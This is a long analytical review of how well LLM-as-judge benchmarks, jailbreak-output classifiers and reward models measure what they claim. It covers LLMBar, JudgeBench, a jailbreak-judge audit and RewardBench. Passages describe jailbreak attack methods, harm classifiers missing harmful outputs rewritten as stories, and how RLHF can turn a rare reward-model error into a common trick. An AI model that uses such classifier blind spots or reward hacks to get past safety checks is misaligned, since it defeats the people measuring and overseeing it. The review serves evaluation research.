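Zeng and colleagues also wanted a test that would help people choose between judges, and the adversarial half has a clear advantage here. They ran four of the models, each with the plain prompt and the best one, on three ordinary test sets (FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench). On each set, the eight judges had similar scores. On the adversarial half, the stronger models scored far higher than the weaker ones, and judges scored higher with the better prompts than with the plain one. Someone who saw only the ordinary results might have chosen ChatGPT, which cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-4.

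Some of this separation may come from cleaner labels rather than from adversarial selection. Noisy labels shrink the differences between judges, since no judge can reliably predict an arbitrary label. NATURAL draws on the same kind of material as the ordinary sets, yet GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on it by 14.5 points. But NATURAL did little to separate prompts. GPT-4's scores with nine prompts ranged from 91.5% to 96.0%, and 100 pairs are hardly enough to distinguish scores that close. On the adversarial set, its scores ranged from 73.1% to 82.8%.

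Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as prioritizing faithful execution of the instruction, raised GPT-4's score from 73.1% to 80.8%. When the prompt also asked for written reasoning, the score fell to 76.6%, because GPT-4 often focused on the surface qualities of the worse response. The best prompt kept the rules and added two steps before the verdict: the judge wrote up to three questions for checking whether a response is good, then wrote its own answer to the instruction.

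On an extra set about two-digit addition in base 9, GPT-4 picked the right sum in 21.3% of verdicts when given the rules alone. Adding the same prompt's two preparatory steps raised this to 93.5%. Few people need a judge for base-9 arithmetic, so this gain would barely change its general accuracy. But it shows that the judge had been choosing between sums without working them out, and that the preparatory steps can remedy this.

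### Newer judges and prompts

The natural half has since become too easy to separate strong judges. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o with LLMBar's plain prompt scored 97.5% on NATURAL, the equivalent of two or three wrong pairs, and 84.5% on ADVERSARIAL. With a different prompt, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 85.3% on ADVERSARIAL, and GPT-4o scored almost exactly the same. The gap between the halves has narrowed from 20 points for GPT-4 to 13 for GPT-4o, and it may well be smaller for the strongest models of late 2026.

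Shi and colleagues also tried eleven prompting methods on eleven open models. Average accuracy varied by 5 points on NATURAL (81.7% to 86.8%) and by 21 on ADVERSARIAL (54.0% to 74.9%), so the adversarial half again separated the prompts much better. But a larger difference helps in choosing a judge only if the judge that scores higher also does better in use. Two of the prompts show how this can fail. One comes from HREF, a test of instruction following with human-written reference answers. The other, PrePAIR, has the judge list the faults of each response separately before comparing them.

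| Test set | HREF prompt | PrePAIR |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar NATURAL | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench | 76.5% | 72.6% |
| InstruSum (summaries written to instructions) | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| HREF | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| LLMBar ADVERSARIAL | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Mean of the five | 72.5% | 74.0% |

The HREF prompt scores 2 to 4 points higher on all four non-adversarial sets. PrePAIR has the higher average because it leads by 17.5 points on the adversarial set. Based on the two LLMBar scores, PrePAIR would be the better choice only if more than about 12% of cases were adversarial. The exact threshold is uncertain because the difference on NATURAL is small, but the HREF prompt also leads on the other three non-adversarial sets.

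LLMBar's adversarial half seems to be a better guide for comparing models than for comparing prompts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen judges on it, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat. The judges also did an easier task, comparing answers from six models of very different ability to 650 questions, some of them from real users. For every pair of answers, the study recorded whether the judge changed its verdict when the order changed. Judges that made more errors on the adversarial pairs were usually also less consistent on the easier ones (rank correlation 0.80).

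A correlation this high means that an adversarial score can be evidence of how a judge behaves on ordinary cases. But the thirteen judges differ enormously in ability, so almost any two sensible tests would rank them similarly, and the result is less useful for choosing between two strong judges. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can prefer the same wrong answer in both orders. And a rank correlation depends only on how the judges are ranked, so it would still be 0.80 if every judge made half as many errors on ordinary cases, or twice as many.

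## Pairs chosen because a model sometimes answers wrongly: JudgeBench

LLMBar removed pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) instead kept questions that GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The selection did not depend on whether a judge could pick the correct answer in the resulting pairs. GPT-4o still did poorly when it judged them, and the abstract describes many strong models, including GPT-4o, as just slightly better than random guessing.

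### From hard questions to pairs

The questions come from existing tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro for knowledge, LiveBench for reasoning and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench for programming. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Have one model answer a hard question several times.
2. Mark each answer as right or wrong.
3. Drop the question if all the answers are right or all are wrong.
4. Pair a right answer with a wrong one. The gold label is the right answer.

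The third step removes most questions. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. Tan and colleagues drew 154 knowledge pairs from these, 11 for each of 14 disciplines, and added 98 pairs in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding, for a total of 350. To check the effect of size, they expanded the knowledge part to 770 pairs. Six judges kept the same ranking, although GPT-4o's score on this part fell by about four points.

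Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model to keep style from revealing which one is right. If a strong model had written the right answers and a weak one the wrong answers, a judge could score well by recognising the strong model's style. The right answers average 562 tokens (word fragments) and the wrong ones 561, so a preference for long answers neither helps nor hurts. Unlike LLMBar's misleading responses, JudgeBench's wrong answers are ordinary failed attempts by GPT-4o.

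These pairs are close to the cases that arise naturally when a developer samples several answers from a model and uses a judge to pick one. The choice affects correctness only if some answers are right and others wrong. If the developer samples two answers per question, and a quarter of the questions produce one right and one wrong answer, then using a judge that picks correctly from 80% of those pairs, instead of choosing at random, would raise the share of correct final answers by 7.5 percentage points (0.25 × 30). The cases are different when a judge compares different models or grades answers to questions with no checkable solution.

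### The supplier's disadvantage

Tan and colleagues suspected that pairs of GPT-4o's answers would be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge, so they ran the pipeline again with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 270 pairs.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |

Claude leads GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails by 9.1 on its own. Somebody choosing between the two judges would therefore pick a different one depending on the set, although the pipeline, prompt and scoring rule are the same. Claude's set has proportionally more knowledge questions, but this hardly affects the result. With the same mix of subjects, Claude's scores on GPT-4o's pairs would average 63.8%.

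A model that supplied the answer pairs is at a disadvantage when it judges them, because they come only from questions it can't answer reliably and each wrong answer is a mistake it is prone to make. Similarly, the language models in the AFLite experiments fell in the rankings on tests filtered with the pretrained model they were built on.

Tan and colleagues reply that Claude's pairs are harder in general because Claude is the stronger reasoner, and note that even GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on its own pairs. They also found similar gaps between the other models on both sets, and concluded that comparisons between models are consistent whichever model supplies the pairs. This is a reasonable defence of comparing judges that supplied no pairs, but it doesn't justify comparing GPT-4o with Claude.

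Newer results support the reply on the order of the judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested four judges that return a verdict without writing out their reasoning. They scored 81.1% to 84.6% on GPT-4o's pairs and 73.7% to 78.3% on Claude's, and the same two judges scored highest on both sets. Each judge scored 5 to 9 points lower on Claude's pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.5 points lower. The scoring rules differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that harder pairs explain less than half of Claude's drop.

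The size of the gap between two judges is less stable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that also returns verdicts without reasoning. On 270 of GPT-4o's pairs, GPT-6 scored 93.0% and JEV scored 81.3%. On 170 of Claude's pairs, they scored 94.7% and 70.9%. The gap doubled from about 12 points to 24, even though neither judge had supplied any of the pairs.

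### What a guess would score

JudgeBench shows the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and counts the pair as wrong if the verdict changes. With a plain prompt that allowed no ties, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, a result Tan and colleagues call no better than random guessing. The 56.6% comes from a fuller prompt that asks the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the responses.

A random guesser's score depends on how it guesses. It scores 25% (½ × ½) if it flips a separate coin for each order, since it must be right both times, and 50% if it flips one coin per pair and picks the same response in both orders. A judge that always picks whichever response comes first is right in only one order on every pair, so it scores zero.

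More generally, let s be the judge's score and c the share of pairs on which it changes its verdict. A judge with no skill is equally likely to be right or wrong on the remaining pairs, and on a pair where the verdict changes, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Without ties, this gives

no-skill score = (1 − c) / 2

accuracy of a single verdict = s + c / 2

GPT-4o's score of 50.9% is therefore at chance only if GPT-4o never changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. If it changed its verdict on a quarter of the pairs, a judge with no skill that did so equally often would have scored 37.5%, and GPT-4o's single verdicts would have been right 63.4% of the time.

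Li and colleagues ran newer judges on the same 350 pairs in both orders. The no-skill column follows from the formula.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changed | No-skill score | Right in one fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.9% | 0.9% | 49.6% | 93.1% |
| JEV | 74.0% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3% | 26.3% | 36.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.3% | 28.3% | 35.9% | 64.0% |
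| Laya English | 9.1% | 79.7% | 10.1% | 48.9% |

GPT-4.1's score of 58.3% is close to 50% but well above what guessing earns on this test. Laya English, a small open model that is guessing, scores 9.1%. When GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 79% of the time. Most of GPT-4.1 mini's inconsistency is a preference for whichever response is shown first. It chose the first response in both orders on 83 pairs and the second on 16.

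GPT-4o did better than chance in a later test with a different prompt and scoring rule, but it was far from dependable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports 66.7% agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and the gold labels. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The same correction applies to the fine-tuned judges, most of which scored significantly below the random baseline, according to Tan and colleagues. Prometheus 2 7B, for example, scored 34.9% and changed its verdict on 52.3% of the pairs. A judge with no skill that changed its verdict equally often would have scored at most 24%.

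The rule also favors reward models over pairwise judges. A reward model scores each response separately, so the order can't change its choice, and one with no skill would still score 50%. Tan and colleagues report 62.3% for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 40.9% for the ordinary Llama model as a pairwise judge. Some of that difference could come from the rule. In Li and colleagues' data, a newer reward model, Skywork V2, and GPT-4.1 score almost the same when each pair appears in one order (71.1% and 71.7%). Requiring both orders to be right would leave Skywork's score unchanged but lower GPT-4.1's, putting Skywork 13 points ahead.

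Counting a pair only if the judge gets it right in both orders is sensible, since a verdict that depends on the order is of little use. But comparing the resulting score with 50% is a mistake.

### Judging as problem-solving

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions directly. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of questions the model solved and the second is its score as a judge.

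| Model | All subjects | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

The models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges. The two overall figures are probably close by coincidence, because a guess is far more likely to be right on a pair than on an open question. GPT-4o's solving rate was also unlikely to be very high or very low, since it gets these questions right only some of the time. The figures match less closely within subjects. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but in coding they were better at writing a correct program than at recognising one.

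Subramanian's experiment with reference answers is stronger evidence that a judge is limited by its ability to solve the question. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer to each question, and the judges only had to check which response agreed with it. Of the fourteen judges that ran without written reasoning, eleven then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, up from between 69.1% and 84.6% without the reference. Giving a judge time to reason has a similar effect, and raised GPT-5.6's own score from 84.4% to 93.1%.

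JudgeBench mostly measures whether a judge can work out the answer to a hard question, or at least find the flaw in a wrong solution. A low score is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use the judge to grade mathematics or select training data by correctness. It is much weaker evidence about how well the judge assesses tone, helpfulness or obvious mistakes. GPT-6 beat JEV by 14.6 points on JudgeBench, but each agreed with 92.5% of the labels on 1,500 RewardBench pairs, which cover chat, safety and easier reasoning. A blind human check of a subset of the RewardBench pairs put GPT-6 about three points ahead, still a much smaller lead than on JudgeBench.

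Norman and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch. They ranked 21 judges by chance-corrected agreement, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores are so close together that the ranks there exaggerate small differences, but Llama's agreement on JudgeBench was clearly poor.

### How the scores aged

GPT-4o's 56.6% dates from 2024. The published version of the benchmark already includes a score of 80.9%, for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Under the same two-order rule, Li and colleagues measured 91.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The error rate on the same pairs has fallen from 43% for GPT-4o to 7% for GPT-6 Astra in about two years.

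Other 2026 studies report even higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking scored 94.7% in Subramanian's tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in Norman and colleagues' tests. These scores can't be ranked against one another because the studies used different prompts, reasoning settings and scoring rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 87.4% in Li and colleagues' tests, while GPT-5.4 scored higher there (90.9%) than in Norman and colleagues' tests (81.2%), where its reasoning was switched off. The pairs may also have been in the judges' training data, because the benchmark has been public since 2024.

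The best judges are now close to the highest accuracy that the labels can reliably measure. GPT-6's verdicts differed from the gold label on 24 of the 350 pairs. Members of Li's team re-examined these pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. They agreed with the label on 5 pairs, disagreed with it on 2, and did not settle on a better response for the other 17. Cheaper judges still have room to improve. Claude Haiku 5.5, run without thinking, scored 70.1% in November 2026.

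A score of 93% also measures accuracy only on answers from a 2024 model. The questions were hard because GPT-4o answered them inconsistently, and a judge that can solve them reliably can easily detect GPT-4o's mistakes. In practice, the models being judged improve along with the judges. GPT-6 might have much more trouble detecting its own wrong answers, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Rerunning the pipeline with answers from a current model would test this and would probably make the benchmark hard again.

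## An audit of jailbreak judges that labelled only flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, reports that judges of jailbreak outputs do only slightly better, on average, than a coin flip. The audit tested four judges on outputs that people had labelled, but people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. Half of the outputs behind the reported figure were harmless ones that the fifth judge had wrongly flagged, so the four judges could be far more accurate over everything that the attacked models wrote.

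### How the audit worked

Schwinn and colleagues randomly sampled 100 requests from the test set of *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks on models. They sent these requests to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B) using five prompting methods. The simplest asks directly, many times. Two others automatically search for text to add to the request, and one of these uses a judge's scores to guide the search. In the fourth, a second model rewrites the request. The fifth, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies.

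A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every output between 0 and 1. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure how much a response would help an attacker. A refusal scores zero, and other responses score higher the more specific and convincing they are. The audit used a small fine-tuned version and flagged any output that scored above 0.5.

People labelled only the flagged outputs. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most jailbreak attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text, and that labelling those would have used up their budget on cases where judges and people agree. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. Labellers assessed whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs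 themselves, and paid workers labelled the other 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an output was harmful.

The four judges tested were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's classifier. None of them was used to select the outputs, so the selection did not force any judge's score to zero.

Of the 6,642 labelled outputs, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper attaches the two percentages the wrong way round and calls the mix relatively balanced. Its own description of the data confirms the counts, since the number of outputs falls as the harm score rises. (One passage also gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642.)

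StrongREJECT was therefore wrong on nearly four in five of the flags that people checked. It had done well in its developers' test, where the fine-tuned version's scores differed from human scores by 0.084 on average over 1,361 responses. The two results are compatible because even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when real harm is rare. If an attack makes 10,000 attempts and 50 of the outputs are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and clears 98% of the harmless ones will flag 45 harmful outputs and 199 harmless ones, so only 18% of its flags will be right.

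### Accuracy near 50%

To measure accuracy, Schwinn and colleagues built a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack. A judge that guesses at random or flags every output scores 50% on this subset, whereas a judge that called every output harmless would have scored 78% on the full set.

HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the outputs that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests, and on 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model, and no attack produced outputs that were hard to judge from every model.

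A judge that ranks outputs well can still classify them badly if its cut-off is in the wrong place. To check for this, the audit measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it reliable.

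### What the filter leaves out

Most harmless outputs of an attack are plain refusals, which judges can usually classify easily, but the labellers saw hardly any of them. With "harmful" as the positive class, the audit therefore measures specificity only on StrongREJECT's false alarms. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, the four judges will do worse on these outputs than on harmless outputs in general. Some shared mistakes are likely, because StrongREJECT's fine-tuned version was trained on about 15,000 responses, about 11,000 of them from HarmBench.

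The filter may also make sensitivity look better than it is. The audit contains only the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT caught, and these are probably easier for other judges to detect than the ones it missed. We can't tell from the labels how large the effect is. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias.

Labelling only flagged outputs also limits what the audit can show about attacks. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks from first step to last and found that human ratings of harm did not rise. They took this to mean that optimization doesn't make outputs more harmful. But every output in the comparison had already been flagged. An attack that began with 99 refusals in 100 attempts and ended with 50 could show the same unchanged ratings, because the refusals would be missing at both points. They acknowledge in the paper's appendix that filtering probably raised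 the share of non-refusals, which would explain why the ratings start relatively high.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged outputs would have helped, though a small sample might not be enough. If 300 such outputs all proved harmless, up to about 1% of the rest could still be harmful, which would be many outputs if the unflagged set were very large. Sampling most heavily where the judge is least certain is more efficient. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, an annotator labelled 250 outputs from every band of judge scores, with extra ones from the two bands next to the cut-off. The researchers then weighted each band by its share of all outputs. The judge agreed with the annotator on 80% of the sample, but using human labels instead would have changed the success rates by at most about 7 percentage points and would not have reversed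 any main comparison.

### One judge, three numbers

An invented example shows how much the filter can change a judge's score. An attack produces 10,000 outputs. The filter judge flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful, and all 9,000 unflagged outputs are harmless. A second judge correctly labels 99% of the unflagged outputs, half of the harmful flagged outputs and half of the harmless flagged outputs.

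| Outputs | Number | Second judge right | Second judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, harmless | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 |
| Flagged, harmless | 780 | 390 | 390 |
| Flagged, harmful | 220 | 110 | 110 |

The second judge is right on 9,410 of the 10,000 outputs, an accuracy of 94.1%. Its accuracy on the flagged outputs is 50%. It marks 590 outputs as harmful (110 + 390 + 90), of which 110 are actually harmful, so its precision is 18.6%.

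Each number answers a different question:

- **94.1%:** How often is the judge right about an output picked at random from this attack?
- **50%:** How well does the judge separate real harm from the filter judge's false alarms?
- **18.6%:** When this judge marks an output as harmful, how likely is it that the output really is?

The audit measured the equivalent of the 50%, the figure that matters to someone who wants to use a second judge to check StrongREJECT's flags. It found that these four judges would hardly help. This doesn't mean they misjudge half of what a model writes under attack. But 94.1% is not impressive either, since a judge that never marked anything as harmful would score 97.8%.

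The filter can change the AUROC just as much. The AUROC depends on which harmless outputs are in the set, though not on the proportions of harmful and harmless outputs. Suppose harmful outputs outrank the filter judge's false alarms in 50% of comparisons and outrank refusals in 95%. The AUROC is then 0.50 on the flagged outputs and 0.91 on all 10,000.

The example assumes that the filter judge missed no harmful outputs. If 90 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs were harmful, the judge would have caught only 71% of the harmful outputs (220 of 310), but a study that labelled only flagged outputs would report the same results.

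### The same judges on other outputs

HarmBench's developers report that their classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 outputs. They chose the outputs to include a mix of positive and negative verdicts from the classifier. Unlike the audit's sample, this one therefore includes outputs that the judge used for selection had cleared, though it is not random either. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a compressed version of the classifier on 596 of these outputs and found an accuracy of 90.1%.

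A sample without such a filter shows how much refusals can raise a judge's accuracy. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on two older Llama models, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 outputs. Only 48 were successful jailbreaks. The table gives accuracy and precision for three of the eight judges, calculated from their errors.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Accuracy | Precision |
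|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 22% |
| A judge that never flags | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | – |

HarmBench's classifier missed 44% of the harmful outputs but had an accuracy of 97.4%. All eight judges labelled 918 of the outputs harmless, nearly always correctly. They disagreed on 112, and the classifier was right on roughly four in five of those. Testing the classifier only on contested outputs therefore lowers its measured accuracy by about 18 points, much less than the gap between the validation results and the audit's.

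Leaving out refusals doesn't explain the gap by itself either. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on 330 outputs, none of which were refusals. People had labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks, the same share as in the audit. The best judge was right on 95.2% of the outputs and a much weaker one on 85.5%. Their balanced accuracies, which are the fair comparison with the audit's balanced subset, work out at about 94% and 82%.

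Attacks can also change the style of an output, and some judges are sensitive to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by having a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs as bullet points, news or stories. New human labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of the rewritten outputs, so any change in a judge's errors came from the presentation.

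The story style increased missed harms the most. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the story versions. The miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, while LLaMA Guard 3 missed slightly fewer story versions than originals. Bullet points made little difference. The test included only 50 harmful outputs, so the increase for HarmBench's classifier amounts to 12 extra misses, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

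This test gives cleaner evidence of a weakness than the audit does, because no judge's verdict determined which outputs were included and each output is compared with a story version of itself. It also suggests that style alone doesn't reduce judges' accuracy to chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell from 83% on the originals to 75% on the stories because it missed more harm, though it also raised fewer false alarms, which partly offset the loss. LLaMA Guard 3 was right on 92% of the originals.

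The audit's results probably have several causes. The only harmless outputs it kept were those that one judge had already wrongly flagged, and the attacks made a very large number of attempts that could produce such outputs. Different definitions of harm may also have contributed, because the audit counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, whereas HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or minimal answers. Without labels for the unflagged outputs, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

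### Why the finding matters for attack success rates

Researchers usually summarize a jailbreak test as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests for which a judge reports success. Refusals that the judge clears don't count toward the numerator, so its errors on suspicious-looking outputs can largely determine the rate even when they barely affect its accuracy. In the invented example, the judge with 94.1% accuracy reports a success rate of 5.9% (590 of 10,000), while the true rate is 2.2%.

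The distortion grows when researchers count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless outputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Making more attempts can therefore raise an attack's measured success rate even if every output is harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities validly. Comparing the result of one attempt with the best of thousands can fail both conditions.

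Schwinn and colleagues correct for false alarms by multiplying:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

The corrected rates were much lower for several attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate. The audit works well for estimating StrongREJECT's precision, because people labelled its flags. For the other judges, it covers only the flags they shared with StrongREJECT. In the invented example, the second judge has a precision of 22% on the shared flags (110 of 500), compared with 18.6% on all its flags.

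The formula can overcorrect when a request has several flagged outputs, because the attack succeeds on that request if even one of them is a real success. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance that at least one flag is right is 22% for one flagged output, 71% for five and 92% for ten. Errors on the same request are rarely independent, so the chance for five flags is lower than 71%, but usually still higher than for one. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. Best-of-N makes the most attempts and may collect the most flags, so the correction could partly explain its last place.

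Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed, as Gao points out. In the invented example, it turns 5.9% into 1.1%, which is half the true rate. The published figures for two of the judges that Gao tested show the same problem on real outputs, 45% of which were harmful. HarmBench's classifier flagged 53%, which the correction lowers to 44%, close to the true rate. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that Gao prompted to judge, had a precision of 94% but caught only 17% of the harmful outputs. It flagged 8.4% of all outputs, which the correction lowers to 7.9%.

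Missed harm can change which model looks safer. According to Wan and colleagues' human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama 2's outputs and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference that could easily be chance. HarmBench's classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%. Llama 3's rate was lower mainly because the classifier missed 16 of that model's 26 harmful outputs, most of them misinformation. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals. Correcting for precision would help with OpenAI Moderation's false positives but not with the harm that HarmBench's classifier missed.

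Precision also varies between attacks, so correcting the rate for an attack requires labelled outputs from that attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calibrates its judge on 859 human-labelled responses to ten attacks. Two attacks were added to the benchmark later, and it has no labelled responses for them.

### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

Schwinn and colleagues built two datasets from their labels. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy on these requests is 70%, compared with 53% or 57% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). JudgeStressTest keeps 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label.

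ReliableBench is meant for comparing attacks on requests where a judge's verdict is more trustworthy. Part of its gain may be luck, because the audit used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the gain. The balanced subset has about 27 outputs per request. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, picking the best 41 afterwards would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Testing the judges on new outputs for the 41 requests would show how much of the gain is real. The selection could also remove whole kinds of harm that judges handle badly, such as subtle propaganda, so an attack's success rate on the remaining requests wouldn't cover them.

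On JudgeStressTest, the average accuracy of the four original judges can't exceed 25%, because at most one of them was right on each output. A new judge's score has no such limit, but it can still be low if the new judge shares the original judges' weaknesses. The audit tested for shared weaknesses by leaving out each judge in turn and checking its accuracy on outputs that the other three all got wrong. The omitted judge was usually wrong too. Three of the four judges were right on only 17%, 23% and 30% of these outputs. If the judges' errors were independent, these three would have matched their overall accuracies, which were all above 50%.

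Because the judges share these errors, a unanimous panel can be wrong. For several requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost completely but mostly contradicted the human labels. On Wan and colleagues' unfiltered outputs, by contrast, unanimous verdicts matched the human label at least 99% of the time, mostly because they were verdicts on obvious refusals.

A judge's accuracy on all of an attack's outputs can fall outside the range of its scores on the two datasets, because both contain only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. The invented judge is right on only half of the outputs it flags, yet its overall accuracy is 94.1%, far above even the 70% on ReliableBench.

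## Do benchmark scores predict results in use? RewardBench, PPE and RewardBench 2

Accuracy against human labels is usually a stand-in for something developers care about more, such as better answers from a chatbot. With a reward model, researchers can measure that directly by using the reward model to pick responses or train another model, and then testing the result. These experiments can show whether a reward model that does badly on hard or adversarial cases also does badly in use.

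### Picking responses and training models

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the reward model more good responses to choose from, but also more bad ones that it might score too highly. If 1 response in 1,000 is bad but outscores every good one, the user will see a bad response 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

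The second use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer adjusts a model so that its responses earn higher scores from a reward model, which has usually learned to imitate human preferences. Most methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training found the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the odds of a given kind of response would become

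new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is its lead in score over the alternatives (all equal, for simplicity) and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 uses a trick that earns 0.5 points more than any other response. With β at 0.05, training would multiply the odds of the trick by about 22,000, and its share of responses would rise from 0.01% to 69%. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction.

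General accuracy is defined over a fixed target population, so an error on 1 response in 10,000 hardly affects it. Training a model against a reward model changes which responses appear and can make that rare error common, so the reward model's worst cases can end up determining the result. This happens only with bad responses that the reward model overrates and that the model in training can learn to write. If that model would never produce the misleading response in an adversarial pair, the reward model's failure on the pair does no damage.

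### RewardBench

Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. The benchmark's four categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Chat Hard includes adversarial pairs from LLMBar, so these pairs count toward the overall score.

*RewardBench* called for more research on whether the benchmark's scores predict the results of training. Reward models have since improved so much that Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark lists it as saturated.

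### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models' benchmark scores with people's opinions of the language models trained using them. They picked nine popular, high-scoring reward models from RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored the same responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one and another, drawn at random from the ranking, became the "rejected" one.

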